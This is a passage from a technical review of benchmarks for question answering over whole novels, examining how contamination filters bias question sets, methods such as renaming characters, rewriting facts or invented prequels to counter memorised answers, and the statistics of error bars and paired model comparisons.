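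LURCH has the same gap. Qin and colleagues screened their questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro and then tested newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. The filter would have missed any questions that the newer models could answer without the book but Gemini 2.5 Pro could not.

Builders can run the closed-book test on each new model and publish the result beside its open-book score. This is more practical than rerunning the filter with every new generation of models, which would keep shrinking the benchmark and make old scores no longer comparable. For the models already tested, Du and colleagues have released a verdict on every question in every test. Anyone can use these verdicts to remove the roughly 130 questions that o1 answered without the book and see whether the ranking changes.

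Filtering with some of the models under test could also make a comparison unfair. If two models read equally well but only one was used in the filter, that model loses the questions it could answer from memory, while the other may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions from memory. The effect looks small in SagaScale, because the models used in the filter and those left out have similar closed-book scores. It would be larger in a benchmark that screened questions with a single model and then ranked that model against others.

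### Why popular questions disappear

SagaScale's web check and realism filter are both more likely to keep questions about facts that many websites mention. These are also the questions that models are most likely to answer correctly without the book, so the contamination filter, which runs last, tends to remove them.

An example with invented numbers shows what this costs. Suppose a builder starts with 1,000 questions about well-documented facts and 1,000 about obscure ones.

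| | Well-documented | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Left after web check and realism filter | 900 (90%) | 200 (20%) | 1,100 |
| Left after contamination filter | 45 (5%) | 120 (60%) | 165 |

The contamination filter alone would leave 650 of the 2,000 questions, and the two earlier steps alone leave 1,100. If the filter removed questions independently of the earlier steps, about 358 would survive all three. Only 165 do, because the filter and the earlier steps remove opposite kinds of question.

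Whether this happened in SagaScale, and how strongly, can only be inferred from how the filters work. Du and colleagues could measure it by publishing all 11,584 pairs with the step that removed each one.

The order of the filters also affects which questions survive. The realism filter bases its cutoff for each novel on the question with the most search results, which is likely to concern something famous. The contamination filter may well delete that question later, but by then other questions about the book have already failed to reach the cutoff. Running the contamination filter first would let some of those questions through and avoid web searches for answers that models already know.

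The questions that remain probably lean towards obscure details. One of the two examples that Du and colleagues print from the finished benchmark concerns a star that Yun Tianming gives to Cheng Xin in the *Three-Body* series. The gift is an important event in the story, but the question asks in which era people discovered that the star had planets, which few readers would wonder about and fewer would remember. The answer is year 61 of the Deterrence Era.

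Two printed examples can't establish a pattern, and nobody has compared the questions that passed SagaScale's filter with those it deleted. Du and colleagues sorted the finished questions into types, such as those about places, characters or reasons, and found a varied mix. But these types don't show how obscure a question is, since one about a character's motive can be as obscure as one about a date. Some questions may also pass because they connect two well-known facts that no website mentions together, and these would be excellent test questions. A builder could find out how common they are by asking readers to label a few hundred surviving questions and a few hundred deleted ones as central or minor.

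The next section covers methods that deal with memorised answers by changing the book or the score instead of deleting questions.

### How wrong answers build up

The filter deletes a question when a model's answer matches the reference answer, so errors in the answer key affect which questions remain. If the reference answer is wrong, a model that remembers the book correctly won't match it, and the question stays. The filter therefore removes sound questions but keeps most of the faulty ones.

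Suppose a builder has 10,000 pairs, of which 1% have a wrong reference answer, and the filter deletes 90% of the sound pairs.

| | Sound pairs | Wrong answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 9,900 | 100 | 1.0% |
| After the filter | 990 | 100 | 9.2% |

The filter hasn't created any errors, but the share of wrong answers is now nine times as high. In general, if e is the share of wrong answers before the filter and s is the share of sound pairs that survive it, the share of wrong answers afterwards is:

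e′ = e / (e + (1 − e) × s)

The formula is slightly too pessimistic because it assumes that the filter keeps every question whose listed answer is wrong. A model may have learned the same mistake from the same faulty web page, so its answer matches the listed one and the filter deletes the question. If that happened to a quarter of the wrong listed answers in the example, their final share would be 7.0%. Filtering also raises the share of vague questions with several defensible answers, because a model can easily give a good answer that isn't the listed one.

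Du and colleagues found faults in 5 of 100 SagaScale pairs that survived the contamination filter, but they didn't report a check of the pairs before it, so the filter's effect on the error rate has to be inferred. If the filter kept between 9.7% and 16% of sound pairs, an earlier error rate of just 0.5% to 0.8% would have been enough to produce those five faults. Allowing for the small sample, the earlier rate could have been between about 0.2% and 2%. On this reading, the web check worked well, but the later filter undid much of its benefit.

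These errors matter most for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79.6% of the questions correctly with the full novel, so it missed about 20%. If 5% of the reference answers are faulty and the judge marked Gemini wrong on all of them, those faults account for about a quarter of its apparent mistakes. For a model that scored 90%, they would account for half.

The remedy is to check answers by hand after the filter, when there are far fewer pairs to check and nearly all the errors are still among them. Feng and colleagues built DocScope in this order. A model wrote the questions, the blind test removed those that models could answer without the documents, and 13 annotators then wrote the final answers and marked the evidence for each. They spent 260 hours on 1,300 questions, or 12 minutes a question. At that pace, checking all the SagaScale questions that passed the filter would take about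 225 hours, though finding evidence in a novel is likely to take longer than in a 50-page document. A team with less time could begin with the questions that every model gets wrong even with the whole book, since those are the most likely to have wrong reference answers.

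## Changing the book or the score instead of deleting questions

A contamination filter can remove most of a benchmark's questions. To keep them, builders can alter the novel so that remembered answers are no longer correct, ask about newly invented material, or leave the test unchanged and adjust the score for memory. None of these methods fully removes the effect of memory, and some make the test harder in ways that have little to do with reading.

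### Renaming the characters

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) expected models to know many novels already, so for *∞BENCH* they had annotators replace the names of main characters and other prominent names in each book with unrelated ones. They made the same changes in the questions and answers. Their sources were the study-guide websites SparkNotes and CliffsNotes, so models probably know the plots of these books well.

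Renaming characters blocks only the most direct use of memory. Suppose a builder renames everyone in *Great Expectations*, so that Pip becomes Martin, and asks who Martin's secret benefactor is. The answer is now an invented name, which a model can't give without the text. But the plot, the setting and nearly all of Dickens's sentences are the same. Given the text, the model can recognise the book, recall that the benefactor is the convict, and search for the convict's new name. A closed-book test wouldn't detect this shortcut.

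Karpinska and colleagues observed this kind of recognition when they gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from ∞Bench's altered novels. The model identified both the original novels and the changed names. They mention this in a footnote and don't give the number of excerpts, so how often it happens is unknown.

A later test suggests that renaming left most of the problem in place. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o 100 of ∞Bench's multiple-choice questions without giving it the novels. It got 77% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With passages from the books, it got 83%. Some of the 77% may come from answer options that are easy to rule out, but the passages added only six points, so the questions don't measure much reading.

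More thorough replacement takes a lot of work. In *LV-Eval* (Yuan, Ning and colleagues, 2024), annotators chose keywords and phrases for each question, wrote substitutes, and applied them throughout the text, question and answer. They then checked the altered text for conflicts and revised the substitutions until none remained. Four of the benchmark's datasets needed 1,918 replacement rules for 558 questions, or 3.4 per question. At that rate, SagaScale's 1,124 questions would need about 3,900 rules. Checking them would also take longer, because LV-Eval's long texts are mostly separate documents joined together, while a novel refers back to its own events throughout.

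Renaming may also make a text harder to reason about. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced a growing share of the real names in template-built documents with fictitious ones. Accuracy fell as the share rose from zero to 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. The paper's explanation is that a half-altered document contains false statements about familiar things, which conflict with what the model has learned. When every name is invented, this conflict disappears, but the names are still unfamiliar.

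If the same is true of fiction, renaming only the main characters is an awkward compromise, because the places and minor characters stay familiar. A lower score after renaming could then reflect confusion from the mix of new and familiar names as well as the loss of memorised answers.

### Translating the novel or inserting a story

*XL²Bench* (Ni, Cai and colleagues, 2024) altered its novels in three ways. In the first version, a language model translated Chinese novels into English and English novels into Chinese. In the second, a model identified names, places and times and replaced them throughout. In the third, the team inserted an unrelated short story as an extra chapter and added questions about it.

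Translating a book stops a model from using memorised wording but leaves the events unchanged. SagaScale's translated Western novels kept no more questions per book than its English ones. Inserting a story adds some questions that a model can't answer from memory, but it doesn't stop the model from answering the original questions that way.

Ni and colleagues compared the versions using one model, InternLM2-Chat-20B. The table gives its scores on five of the 13 tasks, out of 100.

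| Task | Original | Translated | Details replaced | Story inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chapters | 53.3 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Answering questions | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Summarising the novel | 17.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| Describing a character | 22.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Analysing relationships | 28.9 | 13.9 | 17.7 | 15.6 |

Ni and colleagues take the lower scores as evidence that their changes reduce the effect of contamination. The last column makes this doubtful. Inserting a story doesn't stop a model from remembering the rest of the novel, yet the score for describing characters fell about as far as it did after translation. Something else must have lowered it, perhaps the added questions or the longer text. Also, all of these tasks except chapter counting use word-overlap measures, and a score in Chinese isn't directly comparable with one in English.

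### Rewriting facts so that memory is wrong

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, change the facts that an answer depends on. Their method has four steps.

1. DeepSeek-R1 tries each question without the text, then tries a reworded version and a contradictory version with the text. The method flags the question if the model answers correctly without the text, fails on the reworded version, or gives the original answer to the contradictory one.
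2. The model reasons through a flagged question, and software uses that reasoning to search for the passages containing the evidence. The model has to answer correctly from those passages alone.
3. A model writes several versions of the passages that contradict the original fact. In one example, Dubai becomes Mars.
4. Software chooses one version and puts it into the text.

The choice in the last step depends on perplexity (PPL), a measure of how unexpected a model finds a piece of text. For a question q and a rewritten passage C, the score is:

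score = PPL(q) − PPL(q | C)

Fang and colleagues choose the passage with the highest score and describe it as the one that most strongly contradicts the model's knowledge. It isn't clear that the formula measures this. PPL(q) is the same for every candidate, so the highest score goes to the passage that makes the question least surprising to the model. This may favour passages that suit the question over those that contradict what the model has memorised.

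They applied the method to four existing question sets, whose texts are much shorter than most novels, and changed between 61% and 81% of the questions in each. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 72% to 42% and GPT-4o's from 69% to 45%. On MuSiQue, where models had answered the fewest questions without the text, five of the eleven models improved slightly. This supports the method, because if the rewriting had merely damaged the texts, scores on MuSiQue should have fallen too.

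Fang and colleagues also tried replacing each HotpotQA answer with a random alternative. Averaged over ten models, accuracy was 60.3% on the original questions, 45.4% with random replacements and 40.5% with the chosen contradictions. Random replacement therefore accounted for most of the drop, and the chosen contradictions lowered accuracy by only about five more points.

Some of the drop may also come from rewritten passages that are unclear or inconsistent with the rest of the text. The team judges its rewrites by how far scores fall, but scores can fall either because the rewriting is bad or because the model can no longer rely on memorised answers. Having people answer a few hundred of the altered questions would help distinguish the two.

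Counting how often a model gives the old answer is also useful. A model that still answers "Dubai" when the text says Mars is probably relying on memory, whereas an answer of "Paris" probably means it just misread the text. Fang and colleagues ran a similar check with their contradictory questions, and Claude 3 Haiku gave the original answer to 40% of those from HotpotQA.

Keeping the text coherent would be much harder in a novel. Early in *Great Expectations*, Pip steals a file for the convict. Several chapters later, a stranger stirs his drink with that file, and later still a filed-through leg-iron turns up beside Pip's injured sister. If a benchmark builder changed the file to a hammer in the opening chapters, those later scenes would make no sense. LastingBench's search might miss them, because it looks for enough passages to answer the question, not every passage that mentions the fact.

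Facts that appear only once, such as the colour of a coat, are safer to change than facts repeated throughout the book, but models are also less likely to remember them, so there is less need to change them.

### Asking about an invented prequel

PRELUDE leaves the novel unchanged and builds its questions from invented backstories. Yu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o write outlines of what characters did before the story began. Each point in an outline became a test item, and the model being tested has to decide whether that point is consistent with the novel. In one prequel, Eustace Scrubb from *The Chronicles of Narnia* is born in London, but the annotators note that the book gives his birthplace as Cambridge. In another, a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* learns a magical way to march faster, which doesn't suit a largely realistic historical novel.

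Four annotators labelled 795 prequels for 13 novels they had read several times. Each took about ten minutes, or roughly 130 hours in total.

According to Yu and colleagues, 88% of the items require evidence from several parts of the book. This matches their labels, which class 434 prequels as consistent and 267 as contradicting the story broadly, together 701 of the 795 items. The other 94 contradict only a single detail. Counting every consistent prequel is defensible, since a reader would have to check the whole book to be sure that nothing rules it out, but checking the whole book is different from having to combine distant clues. Among the contradictory prequels alone, 74% contradict the story broadly.

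Three people who hadn't worked on the labels judged 100 of the prequels and got 82% right. The best model result on the same prequels was 68.7%, about 13 percentage points lower. Yu and colleagues put the gap at more than 15 points because they use the F1 score, which balances performance on the two labels. The gap was wider when a correct answer also needed valid reasoning. People met that standard 79% of the time, against 43% to 51% for the AI systems checked. The human score is rather low for a test with an answer key, and the annotators couldn't resolve some of their own disagreements.

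Because the prequels were new, no model could have memorised the answers, though it could have memorised the novel, which seems to help. The next table shows accuracy on the 100 items without any of the book and with 40 passages from it.

| Model | No text | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3% | 66.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 62.0% |
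| Qwen3-235B | 57.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.7% | 60.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.7% | 55.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got the highest score in the table without seeing any of the book's text. It scored five items in 100 lower with the passages, a difference that could be chance. Some of its success may not come from memory, since a model might infer from the title alone that magic doesn't belong in a particular novel. The passages came to about 20,000 tokens, while the novels average 408,000, so the results don't show how well the models would do with the whole book.

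Yu and colleagues measure how much of a benchmark memory leaves unsolved:

room left = (human score − closed-book score) / (human score − chance)

With GPT-4o as the closed-book model, they report that the room left is 81% for PRELUDE, 36% for NoCha's public sample of classics and 31% for ∞Bench's multiple-choice questions. PRELUDE has a clear advantage here, but it depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 68.7%, the room left on PRELUDE is (82 − 68.7) / (82 − 50), or 42%. Newer models probably know these novels even better.

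### Reporting scores with and without the book

The easiest option is to change nothing and report closed-book accuracy beside open-book accuracy. Both numbers are useful, but subtracting one from the other doesn't give the share of answers a model got by reading.

NovelQA's results for GPT-4, published in 2024, show why. The model scored 46.88% with the book and 34.30% without it, a difference of 12.58 points (Wang and colleagues print 13.58, apparently by mistake). In round numbers, it answered 47 of every 100 questions correctly with the book and 34 without. It may also have been able to find many of those 34 answers in the text, so the difference of 13 may understate how many questions it could have answered by reading alone. That number would be 47 if it could have found all 34 in the text, and 13 if it could have found none.

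A single estimate within that range needs an assumption. Suppose that reading works equally well on questions the model remembers and on those it doesn't, and that having the text never makes it lose a remembered answer. The share it can answer by reading is then:

r = (open-book − closed-book) / (1 − closed-book)

For GPT-4, this gives 0.1258 / 0.6570, or 19%. The true figure is probably higher, because central events are easier to remember and to find in the text.

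Subtraction can also mislead when comparing models. Claude 2.1 scored 46.04% with the books, almost the same as GPT-4, but only 22.36% without them. The difference is 23.68 points, nearly twice GPT-4's. Ranking by the difference would make Claude 2.1 look like a far better reader, when it may have memorised less and so had more room to improve. The testers also cut less from the long novels for Claude, because its context window was larger.

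Averages can also hide losses. If a model gains 25 correct answers by having the book but loses 12 it would otherwise have remembered, the net gain is 13, the same as if it had gained 13 and lost none. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* about methods for suppressing leaked answers on short benchmarks, and they compare models question by question, sampling several replies to each.

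Builders of book benchmarks could do the same and sort questions into four groups: those a model answers correctly both with and without the book, only with it, only without it, and neither time. Questions answered correctly only with the book are the clearest evidence of reading. Du and colleagues released every verdict for SagaScale, so anyone could produce this breakdown for the models tested there, although it would rest on one reply per question.

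### Separating basic skill from long-context skill

A low score on a long text may mean that a model is poor at the task at any length. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, try to allow for this. They mix a relevant article with distracting ones to produce a text of any length, so they can test the same kind of task on short and long inputs. A model's base ability is its average score S on texts of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens:

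Base = (S₂ₖ + S₄ₖ + S₆ₖ) / 3

Their metric, LongScore, is the proportional change from that base at a longer length l:

LongScore = (Sₗ − Base) / Base

Qwen2.5-14B had a base score of 59.1 and averaged 40.7 on longer texts, for a LongScore of −31.1%. Llama 3.1 8B started lower, at 44.0, but averaged 36.3 on longer texts, for −17.4%. Llama lost less, although Qwen still scored higher on the longer texts. LongScore helps a developer judge whether a method for extending the context window works. Someone choosing a model to answer questions about novels would care more about the average on longer texts. The smallest of the four models compared, Llama 3.2 1B, came second on LongScore despite averaging 20.4 on longer texts. Yang, Jin and colleagues warn that the metric becomes unstable when base ability is low.

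LongScore doesn't correct for memorised answers, which can even raise it. A model that reads well enough to answer 60% of questions on short texts and 30% on long ones would have a LongScore of −50%. If it also remembered 40% of the answers, regardless of how hard they are to find, its scores would rise to 76% and 58%, and its LongScore would improve to −24%, even though it reads no better. 100-LongBench therefore also needs a filter that excludes questions a model can answer without any text.

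Adapting the metric to novels is awkward because nobody can make a 4,000-token version of *Bleak House*. A builder could use as the short text just the evidence passages, which NovelQA's annotators have already recorded for each answer. That would work for a question about one scene, but not for one that depends on hints throughout the book.

### Choosing between the methods

The next table rates each method for use with well-known novels. The ratings are judgements from the evidence above, since no study has compared the methods on the same books.

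| Method | Questions kept | Naturalness of the text | Cost | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming characters | All | Fairly high | Moderate: people choose the names | High: the plot is recognisable |
| Replacing keywords by hand | Nearly all | Fairly high after checking | High: several rules per question | Medium |
| Translation | All, once translated | Depends on the translator | Low if a model translates | High: the events are the same |
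| Rewriting facts | All, with new answers | Low when a fact recurs | Moderate; high with human checks | Low for the changed facts |
| Invented prequels | None; new items replace them | Novel unchanged | About ten minutes per item | Medium: knowing the novel helps |
| Open- and closed-book scores | All | Unchanged | Very low | All of it, but partly visible |
| LongScore | Those that pass a memory filter | Low: joined articles | Low | Whatever the filter misses |

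The obvious first step for a benchmark like SagaScale is to report the open-book and closed-book scores for each question, which takes little work and leaves the novels intact. Renaming and translation offer too little protection to justify altering a whole book. Rewriting facts is more promising as a small separate test. A builder could change a few dozen facts that each appear in only one or two scenes, ask readers to check that the story still makes sense, and count how often models give the old answer. This would show how often a model answers from memory when the text contradicts it, which the open-book and closed-book scores can't show.

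## How many questions are enough to compare models

SagaScale's filters left 1,124 questions, which Du and colleagues call sufficient for benchmarking. That many questions can easily separate a strong model from a weak one, but may be too few to rank two good models or to tell whether a model does worse on longer books.

### The standard error of a score

A model's score depends partly on which questions ended up in the benchmark. If Du and colleagues ran their pipeline again on similar novels, they would get different questions, and every model would score a little higher or lower. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of that variation. For a score p, written as a fraction, on n independent questions, it is:

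SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% when given the full novels, so the standard error of that score is √(0.796 × 0.204 / 1,124), or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 77.2% to 82.0%.

The formula treats the questions as a sample from a much larger hypothetical set, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Someone interested only in these 1,124 questions would need no interval, but most people want to know how well a model reads novels in general. The formula accounts only for chance variation in which questions were sampled, not for errors in the answer key.

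Du and colleagues report their scores without error bars, which is common. When evaluations do report standard errors, these are typically 40 to 60% too small, according to Messing (2026), as summarised in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

### When questions share a book

Treating questions about the same book as independent makes error bars too narrow. SagaScale has 21 questions about *The Mysteries of Udolpho*. A model that struggles with the novel's eighteenth-century prose will probably miss several of them, so the 21 answers give less information about how well the model reads than answers about 21 different novels would.

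The design effect measures how much this matters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kish's work on surveys in 1965 and defines it as the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if every item were independent. For groups of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of questions per book, and ρ is the share of the variation in results that lies between books rather than within them. The questions are independent if ρ is 0, and if it is 1, a model gets all the questions about a book right or all of them wrong.

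SagaScale averages 10.9 questions per book. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9.9 × 0.1, or about 2, so the 1,124 questions carry as much information as about 565 independent ones. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which raises it from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

Even that is too optimistic, because the questions are spread unevenly, with one question for some novels and 55 for the *Three-Body* series. For unequal groups, m should be the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of questions, which is about 20 for SagaScale. The design effect is then 2.9 and the standard error 2.1 points, giving Gemini 2.5 Pro an interval from about 76% to 84%.

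The value of ρ is a guess, and other tests give a wide range. Miller measured how much grouping widened the standard error on two reading tests, RACE-H and DROP, and ρ can be roughly estimated from those results. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when chatbots name individuals, and *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, report ρ directly. The last column applies each value to Gemini's score.

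| Test | Questions share | Questions per group | ρ | SagaScale's SE at that ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H | A passage | 3 | 0.09 | 2.0 points |
| *Who Gets Named* | A prompt | 20 | 0.26 | 2.9 points |
| DROP | A passage | 16 | 0.54 | 4.1 points |
| *DiagnosticIQ* | A maintenance rule | 45 | 0.90 | 5.2 points |

*DiagnosticIQ* is an extreme case because its questions are variants of the same rules. Its thousands of questions are equivalent to only about 130 independent ones, too few to separate three leading models that scored within a point of each other. Questions about different chapters of a novel have much less in common, so SagaScale's ρ is probably nearer the top of the table. Anyone could check this by calculating ρ from the verdicts that Du and colleagues released.

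### Comparing two models on the same questions

Error bars on individual scores make comparisons between models look less certain than they are. When two models answer the same questions, a hard question usually lowers both scores, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels out in the difference between them.

*Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (November 2026) compares two ways of finding passages for the same Claude model on 1,526 NovelQA questions. One method scored 55.7% and the other 56.8%. If each had answered a separate set of questions, the 1.1-point gap would have a standard error of 1.8 points. Because both answered the same questions, the comparison can use only the 183 on which their results differed, roughly 100 going one way and 83 the other. The other 1,343 don't help show which method is better. Counting only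 the disagreements cuts the standard error to about 0.9 points, as much as quadrupling the number of questions would. The gap was still small enough to be chance (p = 0.24).

Two different models disagree more often than one model with two search methods, so the saving is smaller. In general, the standard error of a gap between models A and B is:

SE of gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

The correlation r is high when both models tend to get the same questions right. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined 40 comparisons among five small open-weight models and found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15, which corresponds to an r of about 0.5.

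The next table assumes that r is 0.5, that both models score about 75%, and that the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level.

| Real gap | Questions needed, same for both models | Questions needed for each model, separate sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 14,700 | 29,400 |
| 2 points | 3,700 | 7,400 |
| 3 points | 1,600 | 3,300 |
| 5 points | 590 | 1,200 |
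| 10 points | 150 | 290 |

With 1,124 shared questions, the smallest gap SagaScale can reliably detect is about 3.6 points, before any allowance for shared books. Miller's advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions sounds more generous. It rests on an example in which 969 questions are enough to detect a gap of 3 points. But the example assumes that the tester knows a model's exact chance of answering each question, and SagaScale has only one right-or-wrong verdict per question. (The example also contains a slip. Its stated assumptions give 727 questions, not 969.)

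Kotawala's results suggest a similar limit in practice. The benchmarks were too small to reliably detect any of the seven gaps of 2 points or less, or four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. They were large enough to reliably detect all 23 gaps above 5 points. Two models may still differ in quality when a benchmark is too small to detect the gap reliably.

Pairing also removes much of the design effect, since a book that is hard for both models barely changes the gap between them. Pairing doesn't help when the models are good at different books, perhaps because one has memorised more of the classics. Kotawala found a similar problem with subjects on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions in 14 subjects. Two models were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 independent questions should have been enough to detect. Because the gap came largely from certain subjects, the number needed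 rose to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

A leaderboard compares many pairs of models at once, which makes false differences more likely. Five models form ten pairs, and if all five were equally good, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference about 40% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, therefore argues that rankings need a correction for multiple comparisons as well as pairing. Applying the strictest common correction to all 40 of Kotawala's comparisons roughly doubles the number of questions needed.

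Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead on SagaScale easily passes these tests. It beat the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, by 7.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 if r is 0.5, or 2.2 with a design effect of 2.9. Flash's lead over GPT-4.1 does not pass them. Flash scored 72.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 72.1%, a difference of five questions.

### How slicing uses up the questions

A long-context benchmark should also show how scores change with length, which requires dividing the questions into length bands. The next table lists Du and colleagues' four bands, with the standard error in each for a model that scores 79.6% in every band.

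| Book length in tokens | Questions | Novels | SE if independent | SE with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 128,000 | 165 | 20 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| 128,000–256,000 | 386 | 41 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 256,000–512,000 | 252 | 21 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 512,000–1 million | 321 | 21 | 2.2 | 4.2 |

The boundary between the last two bands seems to be wrong. According to the lengths in the paper's list of novels, only eight books, with 141 questions in total, exceed 512,000 tokens. The count of 321 is right only if the top band starts at about 400,000 tokens. Of the 141 questions, 55 concern the *Three-Body* series, so a model that did badly on that series alone would seem to fail at extreme length.

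Pairing doesn't help when we compare a model's scores across length bands, because each band has different books and questions. If ρ is 0.1, the gap between the model's scores in the shortest and longest bands has a standard error of about 6 points, so even a 10-point drop could be chance.

Du and colleagues report as a main finding that most models got worse as books grew longer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed stable. But they plot cumulative accuracy, the score on all books up to a given length, which hides changes on the longest books. If Gemini scored 10 points lower in the top band than on all the other books, its cumulative score would fall by only 2.9 points, because that band holds 29% of the questions. Gemini may well be stable, but the curve is weak evidence for it.

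A better design uses the same material at every length. Fiction.liveBench takes stories from a website for amateur writers and cuts each one down to several shorter versions that keep the key details, so its comparisons between lengths are paired. However, it has only 36 questions about 30 stories, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, so each question is worth 2.8 percentage points.

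Most tasks in Huang and colleagues' ATLAS have only about 100 items at each length, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of 5 points. The overall score combines many tasks and lengths, and its 95% interval is 1 or 2 points either way after correcting for items that share a text. That is precise enough to show that rankings change with length. Gemini 3.1 Pro led on inputs up to 128,000 tokens, but Claude Opus 4.6 led on the full range up to a million, where GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth to eighth.

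### What SagaScale found in 2025

Du and colleagues tested 12 models, four of them both with and without reasoning, making 16 configurations. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much a single scoring decision can change the result.

| Method | Average when the book fits | Average over all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 62.4% | 27.7% |
| Repeated searches (agentic RAG) | 58.0% | 55.8% |
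| Single search (simple RAG) | 51.5% | 48.1% |

The full text ranks first in one column and last in the other. In the second column, Du and colleagues counted a question as a failure if the novel was too long for the model's context window. Only about 130 of the 1,124 questions were about novels that fit in GPT-4o's window of 128,000 tokens. It answered 65.9% of those correctly, or about 85, which is 7.6% of all 1,124.

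Eleven of the 16 configurations had windows of 200,000 tokens or less, and they averaged 9% under this rule. The five with million-token windows averaged 68%. The overall figure of 27.7% therefore depends mostly on how many long-window models the team chose to test. It would be a fair estimate for someone who wanted to paste any of these novels into a typical model of the time, but it is a poor measure of how well the models read.

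The first column covers only the 14 configurations whose windows could hold at least some of the books, and each score comes from a different set of books. Models with small windows were tested only on short novels, often with few questions. GPT-4o's 65.9%, for example, has a standard error of about 4 points. Du and colleagues warn that these scores aren't comparable between models. Comparing methods within one model is safer, because all three methods cover the same questions.

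Formatting also distorts some of the results. OpenAI's o1 scored 51.7% with the full text and 64.4% with repeated searches, but this gap isn't strong evidence for searching, because 31.1% of the full-text replies didn't contain an answer in the required form. Of the full-text replies that did, about 75% were correct.

### Newer models

The closest thing to an update is *MEMENTO* (2026), in which Zhang, Hwang and colleagues tested several models in November 2026 on 4,708 questions. The questions came from LiteraryQA, NovelHopQA (whose questions each combine several facts from a novel), NovelQA and the English part of SagaScale. MEMENTO itself is a small model they trained to search books and take notes, as the next section describes.

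| Model and method | LiteraryQA (1,940) | NovelHopQA (426) | NovelQA (2,305) | SagaScale (37) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3, full book | 76.6% | 75.8% | 71.9% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.5, full book | 51.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 51.4% | 56.7% |
| GLM-5.3, searching | 71.2% | 43.4% | 72.1% | 91.9% | 69.3% |
| MEMENTO, searching | 70.2% | 72.8% | 64.9% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.5, searching | 10.0% | 9.0% | 19.2% | 16.2% | 13.1% |

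GLM-5.3 does beat GPT-5.5 with full books, but the reported lead is somewhat too large. To save money, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 at most 100 questions from each dataset, 337 in all, and averaged those directly. The three larger datasets therefore count equally in its score, while GLM-5.3's score depends mostly on NovelQA and LiteraryQA. Weighting GPT-5.5's results like GLM-5.3's raises its score to about 59%, with a standard error of about 3 points. GPT-5.5 also had a context window of 232,000 tokens, compared with GLM-5.3's million, which must have lowered its score on the longest novels.

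GPT-5.5 scored 13.1% when searching, but only 21.4% of its attempts produced an answer in the required form, so the score doesn't measure how well it reads. Zhang and colleagues put its accuracy at 57.1% after correcting for this.

The SagaScale column uses only 37 questions, probably from about eight novels, since the team set aside roughly a tenth of the books for testing. Each question is therefore worth 2.7 points. GLM-5.3 answered 28 correctly with the full text, which gives a standard error of 7 points and a 95% interval from about 60% to 87%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's older score of 79.6% is well inside that range, so these results can't establish whether GLM-5.3 reads SagaScale's novels better or worse than the best model of 2025 did. The two scores also come from different questions and judges.

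Such a small sample can be misleading. GLM-5.3 scored 91.9% when searching, 16 points higher than when reading the whole book, which is the reverse of the overall result. That difference is six questions, and even in a paired test it would be statistically significant only if the model, when searching, correctly answered every question that it got right when reading the whole book. Zhang and colleagues call the SagaScale results noisy.

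Leading models may now be too close for even larger sets of questions to separate them. *Reading Between the Chapters* (2026) compares answers by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.7 Sol to 1,853 questions, each of which needs evidence from distant parts of a book. Claude's answer won 578 times, GPT's won 561 times, and 714 were ties. This split is too even to show which model is better. The comparison also isn't a clean test of reading, because Claude had written the questions and GPT was told which sections to use.

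### What a full run costs

Giving a model the whole novel with every SagaScale question takes about 330 million input tokens, compared with about 1.7 million for a single search per question.

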